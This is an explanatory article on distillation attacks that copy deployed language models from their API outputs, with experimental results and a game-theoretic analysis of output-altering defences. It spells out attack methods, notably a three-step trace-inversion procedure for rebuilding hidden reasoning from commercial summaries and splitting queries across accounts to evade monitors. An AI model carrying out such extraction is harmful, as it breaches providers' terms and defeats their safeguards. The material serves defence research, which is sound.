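# Distillation attacks on deployed models: the trade-off between useful outputs and easy imitation

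## How a model can be copied from its outputs

A distillation attack trains one AI model on the outputs of another without the provider's permission. Distillation itself is an ordinary technique. A developer collects the outputs of a capable model, the teacher, and trains a second and usually smaller model, the student, to produce similar ones. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their large language models through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a prompt and returns text. Customers can store their prompts and the answers they receive, and a large enough collection of these is a training set. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported distillation attacks spread over many accounts.

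Providers cannot prevent imitation just by making their outputs less informative, because customers pay for the information. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about a function f for which f(xy) = f(x)/y whenever x and y are positive. Suppose a researcher asks a model to prove that every such function has the form C/x. The proof substitutes x = 1, which gives f(y) = f(1)/y, and writes C for the constant f(1). The researcher needs the substitution to check the claim, and perhaps to reuse the trick. A student model needs it too, since the substitution is the part that carries over to other problems. Deleting that step would teach the student to make claims without proof, but it would also leave the researcher with an unproved claim. Allouah and colleagues see the same conflict in tool use, error corrections and feedback on candidate solutions,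 and they model it as a game between provider and imitator. Antidistillation, which means changing outputs so that they make worse training data while staying useful to customers, therefore depends on finding some difference between reading an output and training on it.

### Training on text, one token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

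To distil such a model, an attacker typically uses supervised fine-tuning, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026): collect prompts, save the teacher's answers, and continue the training of an existing model on the pairs. Training changes the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to lower a loss. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

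ℓ(θ; x, y) = −Σₜ ln p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the student's weights and p_θ for the probabilities it assigns. The loss over the whole training set is the average of this quantity over all the pairs.

Suppose a teacher model is asked how many seats stay empty on a plane with 12 rows of eight seats if passengers may occupy only three quarters of the seats in each row. It answers "It is 24", which we count as three tokens. If the student model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.8 and "24" only 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30, or about 3.22. More than two thirds of that loss comes from the number. Training adjusts the student most strongly on the tokens to which it gave the lowest probability. If the probability of "24" rises to 0.6 and the others do not change, the loss falls to 1.43.

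### What the probabilities add

The technique began with richer data than text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks on the probabilities that a large one assigned to every possible output, which they called soft targets. In their example, a good classifier will rarely mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that error is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot, and the ratio carries information about how the classifier generalises. In the seat problem, a teacher might give 24 a probability of 0.7, 72 a probability of 0.2 and 96 a probability of 0.1. The wrong answers are steps in the calculation, since the plane has 96 seats, of which passengers may use 72. A student given only "24" gets one label at that position, instead of three probabilities q(k) with which to minimise −Σₖ q(k) ln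 p(k), where p(k) is the student's own probability for each answer.

On handwritten digits, a large network trained by Hinton and colleagues made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained without its help made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was trained to match the large network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues first flattened the probabilities in those targets by dividing the large network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, so that the small values would count for more. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After one correction for its tendency to avoid the label 3, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test.

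A model can also be copied from its text alone, without probabilities, and this matters more for the security of an API. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained a small translation model to match a large one over whole sentences. The exact loss, −Σ_y q(y | x) ln p(y | x), sums over every possible sentence y, which is far too many to compute. They replaced the sum with a single sentence, the best that the teacher could find by beam search, a procedure that keeps several promising partial sentences at each step. They trained the teacher, used it to translate the training set, and then trained the student on those translations with the ordinary loss. For German and English, that one sentence carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, yet a student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000. Kim and Rush also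 mention drawing sentences at random from the teacher, which is close to what an API customer does. Averaged over enough draws, the ordinary loss approaches the exact one, so access to probabilities mainly reduces the number of queries an attacker needs.

Providers now withhold many of the output probabilities that make a model easier to copy. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) reports that OpenAI's API already returned only the top 2% of probability values, and Libon and colleagues describe many providers restricting them further because of the risk of extraction. Attackers today must therefore usually work from the model's text alone.

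Comparing two sets of probabilities requires a measure, and most work on the subject uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) ln(P(k)/Q(k)).

The KL divergence D_KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q agree and grows as they differ. Matching soft targets amounts to lowering D_KL(teacher‖student). The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose an undefended teacher picks token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1, while a defended version picks each with probability 0.5. D_KL(defended‖undefended) is then 0.51, and the reverse is 0.37. If the undefended teacher instead gives B a probability of only 0.001, the first figure rises to 2.76 and the second only to 0.69. Allouah and colleagues use the first order to limit how far a defence may alter a model, because it penalises text that the original would hardly ever produce. But the divergence does not measure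 correctness. In the seat problem, a defended model that always answered 72 would be wrong every time, yet its divergence would be 1.61, well below 2.76.

### Behaviour, weights and permission

A student trained in this way has its own weights, and often a different size and design from the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues argued that a model's knowledge is best thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from any particular set of weights, and distillation copies that mapping. Stealing the weights requires a break-in or a dishonest employee and yields the model itself. Changing the model's answers does not prevent this kind of theft.

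An attacker can sometimes recover a very simple model's exact parameters from its outputs. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked logistic regression, a formula with one weight per input feature plus a constant. Each confidence score that the API returns gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for a model with d features. They trained their own model on Amazon's service as a stand-in victim and copied it in 70 seconds with 650 queries. The copy agreed with the original on every input tested. The same approach does not work on a language model with billions of weights that returns only text. The attacker gets an imitation instead, and its quality depends on the prompts used. Diao and colleagues distinguish attempts to copy a teacher's general helpfulness, which need prompts from many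 fields, from attempts to copy one skill, such as mathematics or coding. They consider the narrow kind the more pressing threat because an attacker can use all its queries on the skill it wants.

Whether distillation counts as an attack depends on permission, not on the training procedure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to distill its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller open models. DeepSeek needed no one else's consent to use R1's outputs. The same procedure would be an attack if an outsider ran it against a provider whose terms of service forbid it.

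Alpaca is a well-known early example. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) began with 175 instructions and answers written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expand them to 52,000, for under $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-weight LaMA 7B on the result in three hours, for under $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The near-tie is limited evidence of equal capability, because five of the researchers did the judging and the test used single-turn requests such as emails. The team also found that Alpaca made things up more readily than text-davinci-003, though it had copied some of that model's style, such as its short answers. OpenAI's terms then prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and the Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic research.

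### Earlier defences

By then, researchers had spent several years defending image classifiers against the same kind of copying, in some cases by altering the predictions. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) proposed a small distortion of the class probabilities that preserves the classifier's accuracy and raises the copy's loss. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) used a substitute for the attacker's unknown model to compute how each prediction would change a copy's weights during training. They then altered the prediction, within a fixed limit, to shift the direction of that change as much as possible. On handwritten digits, the attacker's accuracy fell by 30–53%, while the defended model's own accuracy fell by 1–2%. They described usefulness and resistance to copying as "seemingly conflicting" aims.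 Hiding the probabilities and returning only the top label often gave little protection. Copies trained this way were in many cases less than 1% worse, although they were 23.4% worse on a data set of bird species with many classes.

Other defences monitored customers' queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) tracks successive queries from each client and raises an alarm when their distribution departs from the normal pattern. It caught every extraction attack known at the time with no false alarms, but it relies on attackers' queries looking unusual. In *MISLEADER* (2025), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues point out that an attacker may well hold data similar to the customers' own. Diao and colleagues point out that an attacker who divides the queries among many accounts can make each account look harmless. Both weaknesses also apply to language models, because their ordinary customers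 already ask about almost everything.

### Reasoning traces and the tests that measure them

Reasoning models give an imitator more to copy because they write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text, before the final answer. DeepSeek developed R1's reasoning through large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching outcomes that a program can check. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) mentions self-verification and reflection among the behaviors that appeared in an early version. The smaller student models skipped that stage and learned from R1's outputs by supervised fine-tuning, which *DeepSeek-R1* reports worked better for small models than reinforcement learning alone. In effect, an expensive phase of training had become text that another developer could train on. The trace became the most valuable part of the output for an imitator because, according to Libon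 and colleagues, the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. The trace also accounts for most of the training loss, since in a 300-token answer that ends with a one-token result, 299 of the terms come from the working.

Researchers usually measure how much a student model has gained with two sets of mathematics problems, both from 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. One problem gives a herd's morning and evening milk yields over two days and the gallons left after a sale, then asks for the revenue. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from school competitions,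 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each MATH problem comes with a full solution and a final answer in a marked box, so a program can grade answers.

The GSM8K and MATH papers give some indication of how much a student model loses when its training data omits the intermediate steps. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on GSM8K, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. On MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues found a relative gain of only 10% from training on solutions, and their models did worse when they wrote out steps before answering, presumably because the steps were so poor. People wrote the solutions in both datasets, so neither result measures distillation.

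GSM8K and MATH are now easy tests. The undefended teacher that Allouah and colleagues used, a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, solved 87% of GSM8K and 62% of MATH. Researchers keep using them because the problems need several steps and the grading is automatic. A student's accuracy after training on a teacher's outputs is a simple measure of leakage, the capability that has passed from teacher to student, but these tests measure it only for mathematics. According to Diao and colleagues, the campaigns that Anthropic reported also targeted coding and software tool use, which neither test covers.

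## Experiments on what answers, summaries and full reasoning teach a student

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically hide a model's reasoning trace and show customers a short summary, so an attacker who queries their APIs can collect only summaries and final answers. Allouah and colleagues measured what a student model learns from these outputs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with three billion weights, on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and trained another copy on questions and final answers alone. The table gives the accuracy of each student and of one trained on full traces from a small open teacher.

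| Training data for Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview outputs | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 outputs | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini outputs | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Full traces from an open 7B teacher | about 57% | 15.17% |

Allouah and colleagues call the commercial outputs "summaries" in their introduction and "traces" in their appendix. "Summaries" is the better description, since these providers do not normally release the full trace. The last row comes from their main experiments with the R1-distilled teacher, which used full reasoning traces capped at 1,024 tokens.

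On GSM8K, the student scored about 50 points higher with the summaries than with answers alone. On MATH, the summaries added between one and five points, and most of the student's improvement came from the answers.

The student's near-zero scores before tuning are a poor measure of its mathematical ability, because a raw model often fails to set out a solution and mark a final answer as the grader expects. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the raw version of a larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 5.5% of GSM8K, while the version Meta had tuned to follow instructions solved 83.3%. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B solves 36.4% of MATH500, a 500-problem version of the MATH test, before any distillation. That is more than twice the best MATH score in the table, although the two tests use different samples of problems. An attacker could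 therefore have done better on competition mathematics by downloading the tuned model than by distilling into the raw one.

### The same teacher with shorter reasoning

The commercial teachers differ from the open one in ability as well as in what they reveal, so the table cannot isolate the effect of summarising. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, held the teacher fixed. They collected about 280,000 correct traces from each of two large open models and had two smaller models rewrite every trace, keeping the essential steps, which cut the average length to between 9% and 21% of the original. They then trained students with 0.8 to 20 billion weights on the full or compressed traces, and most of them also on answers alone.

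Full traces gave the highest overall accuracy for every student, but the loss from compression was often small. With one teacher, a student with nine billion weights scored 86.6% after training on full traces, and 83.4% or 81.7% after training on compressed ones, depending on which model rewrote them. The key steps mattered more than the amount of text, since cutting the original trace to the same length as the compressed version usually worked no better, and often worked much worse for the smaller students.

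Students trained on answers alone did worst, but how much worse depended on the training method. The nine-billion-weight student scored 78.1% when Griot and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. When they trained all the weights on the same data, it scored 55.0%, and almost every output ran on until it hit the length limit. An eight-billion-weight Llama fell to 18.1% and gave answers two tokens long. Poor results from answers alone can therefore reflect damage to the student, which has learned to skip its working, as well as a lack of information in the answers.

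### Rebuilding the hidden trace

An attacker who cannot see a model's reasoning traces can train another model to write substitutes for them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) call this trace inversion in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. The attacker needs a surrogate, which is a reasoning model whose full traces the attacker can read.

1. The attacker sends 10,000 public questions to the surrogate and saves its traces and answers. Another model condenses each trace into a summary that resembles the commercial provider's.
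2. The attacker fine-tunes an inversion model to recover the trace t from the question x, the answer y and the summary b. Training lowers the average of −ln p(t | x, y, b).
3. The attacker sends 10,000 different questions to the commercial model, gives its answers and summaries to the inversion model, and trains a student on the resulting traces and the commercial model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this on R1, whose real traces are public and averaged 6,131 tokens. Their surrogate was a much weaker model with 1.5 billion weights. The rebuilt traces averaged 4,972 tokens and scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. An ordinary model that they only prompted to write the missing reasoning produced about 1,000 tokens and scored 35. Word overlap does not show that the rebuilt reasoning follows R1's, but the attacker only needs text that trains a student well.

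They then attacked GPT-5.4 mini. The students were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B. JEEBench is a set of hard problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
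| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Traces rebuilt using the weak surrogate | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| Traces rebuilt using R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight Llama's score of 52.4% on MATH500, compared with 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. Llama scored 42.1% with no additional training, so most of that difference reflects the harm done by training on summaries and answers. An attacker who had R1 would have done better to train Llama on R1's own traces, which are free and raised its score to 59.6%. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so such an attacker had little to gain from copying GPT-5.4 mini.

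The better evidence for theft comes from the weak surrogate. Training on the surrogate's own traces lowered Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 19.7%, but training on traces rebuilt with its help from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs raised the score to 31.6%. The gain over the original student was still only 3.3 points for Qwen and 0.2 for Llama. Part of it may also come from the inversion model, which was a fine-tuned copy of the Qwen student and so may have written in a style that suited it. Zhang and colleagues compared five kinds of training data but did not include traces rebuilt from the surrogate's own answers, which would have separated this effect from that of GPT-5.4 mini's outputs.

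Summaries from the same commercial model helped the student that Allouah and colleagues trained but badly hurt both students that Zhang and colleagues trained. The students' different starting levels probably explain this. Allouah's student rose from 1% to 15% on MATH, while Zhang's Llama student fell from 42% to 16% on MATH500. Summaries can teach an untuned model to write some working before it answers, but a tuned model already writes better working than the summaries contain.

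### Whether the student learns an ability or a format

If a student gains mainly from learning to write long, self-correcting solutions, its score after training overstates what it has taken from the teacher. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested this by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason the way R1 does, to imitate the style of R1's traces. R1 often changes course with phrases such as "Wait" or "What if", checks intermediate results and returns to earlier steps. Lippmann and Yang kept only traces with correct answers and trained students on 18,242 problems, using either R1's traces or GPT-4o's imitations.

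Training on R1's traces raised the MATH500 score of a Llama model with three billion parameters from 36.4% to 68.4%. Training on the imitations raised it to 64.2%, which is 87% of the gain from R1's traces. The corresponding share was 95% for a student with eight billion parameters and 54% for one with 32 billion.

The largest student also outperformed GPT-4o. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, GPT-4o solved five with the same prompt. The student solved five before training on GPT-4o's traces and 14 afterwards. Selecting only correct traces may have helped, but it seems likely that the student already had much of the ability and that the training led it to work longer and check its results.

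Lippmann and Yang also altered the imitated traces so that they ended in wrong answers. The three-billion-weight student still reached 48.2%, compared with 40.6% when trained on correct answers without traces. They do not conclude that style is enough, because the altered traces contained correct reasoning up to the final answer. They also did not train students on GPT-4o's ordinary worked solutions for comparison, so some of the gain they credit to style may come from correct steps that any competent solution would include.

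Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on only ten examples, and its average score on five tests rose from 37.8% to 64.0%. Ten worked solutions with wrong answers raised it to 62.6%, and ten containing garbled text raised it to 51.6%. Ten answers without working lowered it to 8.3%. Larger sets, of up to 2,500 examples per source, brought no consistent further gain. Ten examples can hardly teach a model mathematics, so the training must mostly have drawn out an existing skill. Hu, Lu and colleagues, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, likewise found a notable improvement in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples.

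This explanation does not fit every student. The same ten examples raised raw Llama-3.1-8B only from 5.5% to 17.3% on GSM8K and did not improve DeepSeek-Math-7B. The smaller Llama that Allouah and colleagues trained on outputs for about 5,200 problems scored above 50%, which suggests that it learned more than where to put the answer.

A trace also teaches more when it resembles what the student would write itself. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong final answers could improve a student more than correct solutions written by people, because the traces were closer to the student's own output and contained many valid steps. Yang and colleagues found that ten examples from R1 worked less well than ten from a much smaller Qwen model, whose solutions were shorter and easier to imitate.

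Findings about the trained students also conflict. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compares 14 models and finds that the teachers put more reasoning effort into problems that people find harder, with a correlation of 0.64, while the distilled students copied the length of the reasoning but not that pattern. But Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, found distinct patterns of internal activity in distilled models and could use them to lengthen or shorten the models' reasoning, which shows that distillation had changed more than the surface of the text.

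Hiding part of a model's output helps a provider only if an attacker can't get the same benefit elsewhere. Any open reasoning model shows the format, so hiding that protects little. The R1 rows in Zhang's results provide the relevant comparison, between a commercial model's outputs and the best traces an attacker can get for free. Style could still be useful to a defender, and *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a defence that corrupts only the style of the output.

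### Larger students and other subjects

Experiments that use small students and school mathematics probably understate the value of a full reasoning trace. In Lippmann and Yang's experiment, traces that imitated R1's style provided much less of the benefit of R1's own traces for the 32-billion-weight student than for the smaller ones. Griot and colleagues found that compressing the traces lowered their 20-billion-weight student's score by five to eight points. The loss did not vary consistently with student size, though, and their smallest student lost about six points with one of the two teachers.

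The loss from training on compressed traces instead of full ones also depended on the subject. With one teacher, the three larger students lost 4.7–8.5 points in medicine but 1.4–4.0 in science. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical reasoning is dense with facts such as drug names and dosages, so a shorter version has to omit some. In mathematics, the eight-billion-weight Llama did better with compressed traces, scoring 70.2% or 68.1% against 67.1% with full ones. After training on full traces, it often reached the length limit before it answered. A mathematics test that limits output length can therefore make summaries look as useful for training as full traces when they are less useful.

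Coding results are weaker for a different reason. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini with R1's help left Qwen at 28.9% and lowered Llama from 13.1% to 10.0%. R1's real traces lowered Llama to 9.8%. Zhang and colleagues blame the traces' mathematical style and differences in format. *TraceForge* (2026) responds to that mismatch by training its trace-writing model on reasoning from the student's own model family. There may also have been too little data. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) found that two small models got worse at competitive programming as distillation data increased, then improved steeply as more was added. A failed attack with 10,000 examples is therefore weak evidence that a larger one would fail.

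### Why a summary gives partial protection

The length of a summary does not determine how well it protects against distillation. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had a median of 592 tokens and were about a quarter as long as the hidden reasoning. Griot's compressed traces were an even smaller fraction of the full reasoning, yet they preserved up to 96% of the accuracy that students gained from full traces. Those traces were meant to keep the essential steps, while a provider's summary can leave them out. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the problem is to find a number k that makes two vectors parallel. GPT-5.4 mini's summary mentions computing the vectors, setting up a proportion and solving the equations, but it contains none of the numbers or equations, so a student trained on it learns to describe a calculation without doing it.

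The summary still helps an attacker who has another model to fill in the steps. When Zhang and colleagues attacked R1 with the weak surrogate, traces rebuilt from summaries and answers raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 36.3%, and Llama's from 16.6% to 24.2%. Without the summaries, the scores were 29.7% and 16.3%, about the same as before training. With R1 itself as the surrogate, removing the summaries lowered Qwen's score by about four points and Llama's by one. Withholding summaries therefore does the most to hinder attackers who have only weak models of their own, who also have the most to gain from a stronger teacher.

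The attack also remains cheap when the trace is hidden. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini at $173.28. With R1 as the surrogate, increasing the queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%. An attacker can also use the rebuilt traces as a starting point for reinforcement learning, where the student learns from its own attempts and depends less on how faithful the traces were.

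## The game between provider and imitator

An attacker training a student model on another model's outputs can drop the garbled ones, count the clearest ones several times, and favour whichever raise the student's test scores. A defence that works against a student trained equally on all the outputs may therefore work much less well against one trained on a selection. Allouah and colleagues model this as a game in which the provider alters its model's outputs and the attacker then decides how much weight to give each one.

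### What each side chooses

Let x be a prompt and y a complete output, meaning a reasoning trace with its final answer. The game involves three probability distributions over outputs:

- The reference teacher, π_ref(y | x), is the provider's model without any defence.
- The released teacher, π_rel(y | x), is the defended model that customers use.
- The effective training distribution, π_eff(y | x), describes how much each output counts in the student's training.

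The effective training distribution describes the attacker's data, not the student model trained on it. Suppose an attacker collects 100 answers to one prompt, ten clean and 90 damaged. If the attacker counts each clean answer nine times and each damaged one once, the clean answers make up half of the training data instead of a tenth.

Each side has a limit, which Allouah and colleagues express as a KL divergence averaged over prompts:

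E_x[D_KL(π_rel ‖ π_ref)] ≤ ε and E_x[D_KL(π_eff ‖ π_rel)] ≤ ρ.

The fidelity budget ε keeps the defended model close to the original, as a proxy for keeping it useful. The adaptation budget ρ limits how selective the attacker can be. With ρ = 0, the attacker's student is passive and trains on every output with equal weight. A larger ρ allows an adaptive student. The attacker with 100 answers, for example, would need a ρ of at least 0.51. The attacker can only select from outputs the provider released, because the divergence becomes infinite if π_eff gives any weight to an output that π_rel never produces.

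The game also needs a value v(x, y), a number for how much training on output y to prompt x helps the student. The full objective is

V(ε, ρ) = min over π_rel of max over π_eff of E[v(x, y)],

where the average is over prompts x and over outputs y drawn from π_eff, and each side stays within its budget. For any given release, the attacker picks the weights that give the highest average value. The provider picks the release for which that highest average is as low as possible. Customers enter the calculation only through ε.

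### Measuring value with gradients

The mathematics works for any choice of v. Allouah and colleagues illustrate it with a value based on gradients, which describe how a quantity changes as each of a model's weights changes. Let L(θ) be the student's loss on the task the attacker cares about, and θ₀ its weights before training. A small training step of size α on output y moves the weights in the direction ∇ln π_stu(y | x; θ₀), which makes the student more likely to write y. The task loss then changes by about α times the dot product of that direction with ∇L(θ₀). A fall in the loss is good for the attacker, so the value is the dot product with its sign reversed:

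v_grad(x, y) = −⟨∇L(θ₀), ∇ln π_stu(y | x; θ₀)⟩.

Suppose a student has only two weights and ∇L = (−2, −1), so that increasing either weight lowers the task loss. Training on outputs A, B and C pushes the weights in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2) respectively, so the outputs have values 2, 1 and 0. A step of size 0.01 on A lowers the task loss by about 0.02. The same step on C teaches the student to write C but barely changes the task loss.

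A trace's value can also be negative. In one example from Allouah and colleagues, a trace with a negative value began with a sensible remark about a spaceship's speed, then repeated the word "raiding" until it ended. A long but sound calculation of a driver's mileage had a positive value.

The attacker can compute v_grad because it has the student's weights and can measure the loss on held-out problems. The provider doesn't know which model the attacker is training, so it has to use a proxy student, a small model of its own that stands in for the attacker's.

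### Deriving the best responses

For a fixed release, the attacker's best choice is an exponential tilt. It multiplies each output's released probability by e raised to a constant times its value, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

π_eff(y | x) = π_rel(y | x) e^{ηv(x, y)} / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_rel(y | x) e^{ηv(x, y)}.

The constant η sets how strongly the attacker favours valuable outputs, and η = 0 gives the passive student.

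The proof compares the tilt with any other distribution π that the attacker could choose. Putting the formula for π_eff into the definition of the KL divergence splits the logarithm into three parts:

D_KL(π ‖ π_eff) = D_KL(π ‖ π_rel) − η E_π[v] + ln Z,

with every term averaged over prompts. Rearranging gives

η E_π[v] = D_KL(π ‖ π_rel) + ln Z − D_KL(π ‖ π_eff).

The attacker wants to maximize the left side. On the right, D_KL(π ‖ π_rel) can't exceed ρ, and ln Z doesn't depend on π. The last term is subtracted and is never negative, so the right side is largest when that term is zero, which happens only when π equals π_eff. If η is set so that the tilt uses exactly the budget ρ, no other distribution within the budget has a higher average value than π_eff.

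The provider's rule follows from the same argument with the sign reversed. Against a passive student, the provider wants the lowest average value that it can reach within ε. Its best choice is

π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) e^{−λv(x, y)},

where ∝ means "proportional to" and λ sets the strength of the defence. For any alternative π, with Z′ as the new normalising total,

λ E_π[v] = D_KL(π ‖ π_rel) − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ln Z′.

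The right side is smallest when π equals the tilt and the tilt uses all of ε.

Because ε is an average over prompts, a single λ applies to all of them. Prompts whose possible outputs differ widely in value use most of the budget, while the distribution over outputs stays unchanged for prompts whose outputs are all equally valuable. Adding a constant to every value for one prompt has no effect, since the constant cancels in the normalisation. If a player's budget is large enough, it no longer constrains that player. The attacker then trains only on the most valuable output that the provider released, or the provider returns only the least valuable one.

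Different definitions of v lead to different defences. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) approximates the provider's rule with the gradient value, while Product-of-Experts (PoE) uses a value that takes less compute and compares the teacher's probabilities with a proxy student's.

### A worked example with three outputs

Outputs A, B and C from the earlier example have values 2, 1 and 0. If they are the only possible answers to one prompt, and the undefended teacher produces them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average value of its outputs is 1.30.

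With λ = 1, the provider multiplies those probabilities by e⁻² (about 0.135), e⁻¹ (about 0.368) and 1. The results are 0.068, 0.110 and 0.200, which add up to 0.378. Dividing by that total gives released probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The average value for a passive student falls by half, to 0.65, and the provider has used a fidelity budget of 0.32.

An attacker who tilts with η = 1 multiplies the released probabilities by e², e and 1, which reverses the provider's changes. The probabilities in the training data return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average value to 1.30. This takes an adaptation budget of 0.33, which differs slightly from the KL divergence of the provider's tilt because KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions. In general, a provider's tilt followed by an attacker's tilt multiplies the original probabilities by e^{(η−λ)v}, so the tilts cancel whenever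 η = λ.

The defence still helps, because an attacker with the same adaptation budget could have reached an average value of 1.85 by tilting the undefended teacher's outputs, with η of about 1.5. Comparing an adaptive student trained on defended outputs with a passive student trained on undefended ones would make this defence look useless. A fair test therefore uses adaptive students in both cases.

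### What changes when the provider moves first

Each of these tilts is the best response to a fixed opponent, but together they are not an equilibrium. The provider's rule minimises the average value of the released outputs, which is what a passive student learns from. Once the attacker reweights the outputs, that average no longer measures the leakage, and the provider would prefer a different release. The provider also has to commit first, since the attacker sees its outputs before choosing weights. This makes it a Stackelberg (leader-follower) game, in which the provider has to plan for the attacker's response.

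Allouah and colleagues solve it by first simplifying the attacker's problem. The identity above implies that, for every positive η, no attacker within the budget can achieve an average value above (ρ + E_x[ln Z(x)])/η. The lowest of these ceilings is exactly what the best attacker achieves:

Ψ(π_rel) = min over η > 0 of (ρ + E_x[ln Σ_y π_rel(y | x) e^{ηv(x, y)}]) / η.

In the example with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.33, the ceiling is 1.46 for η = 0.5, 1.30 for η = 1 and 1.42 for η = 2. The minimum is at η = 1, which agrees with the direct calculation. Finding it requires a search over only η instead of all possible ways of weighting the data.

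The provider then chooses the release that minimizes Ψ. Allouah and colleagues prove that a best release exists if the number of possible outputs is finite, which a cap on output length ensures. The releases allowed by ε form a closed and bounded set, and Ψ is continuous on it, so it has a minimum. The attacker has a best reply to that release for the same reason.

If η* is the attacker's tilt at this solution, the best release minimises E_x[ln Σ_y π_rel(y | x) e^{η*v(x, y)}]. For a single prompt, this amounts to minimising the average of e^{η*v} instead of the average of v. Putting e^{η*v} in place of v in the provider's rule gives

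π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(−μe^{η*v(x, y)}),

where μ again depends on ε. With the budgets from the example, η* is about 1.1, and e^{η*v} is roughly 9, 3 and 1 for the three outputs. A now stands out from the others much more than it did with values of 2, 1 and 0. The provider should therefore cut A harder than the simple tilt does and allow B more often.

| Released probabilities of A, B and C | Average value, passive student | Average value, best adaptive student (ρ = 0.33) |
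|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (no defence) | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 (tilt with λ = 1) | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 0.14, 0.40, 0.46 (solution of the full game) | 0.68 | 1.27 |

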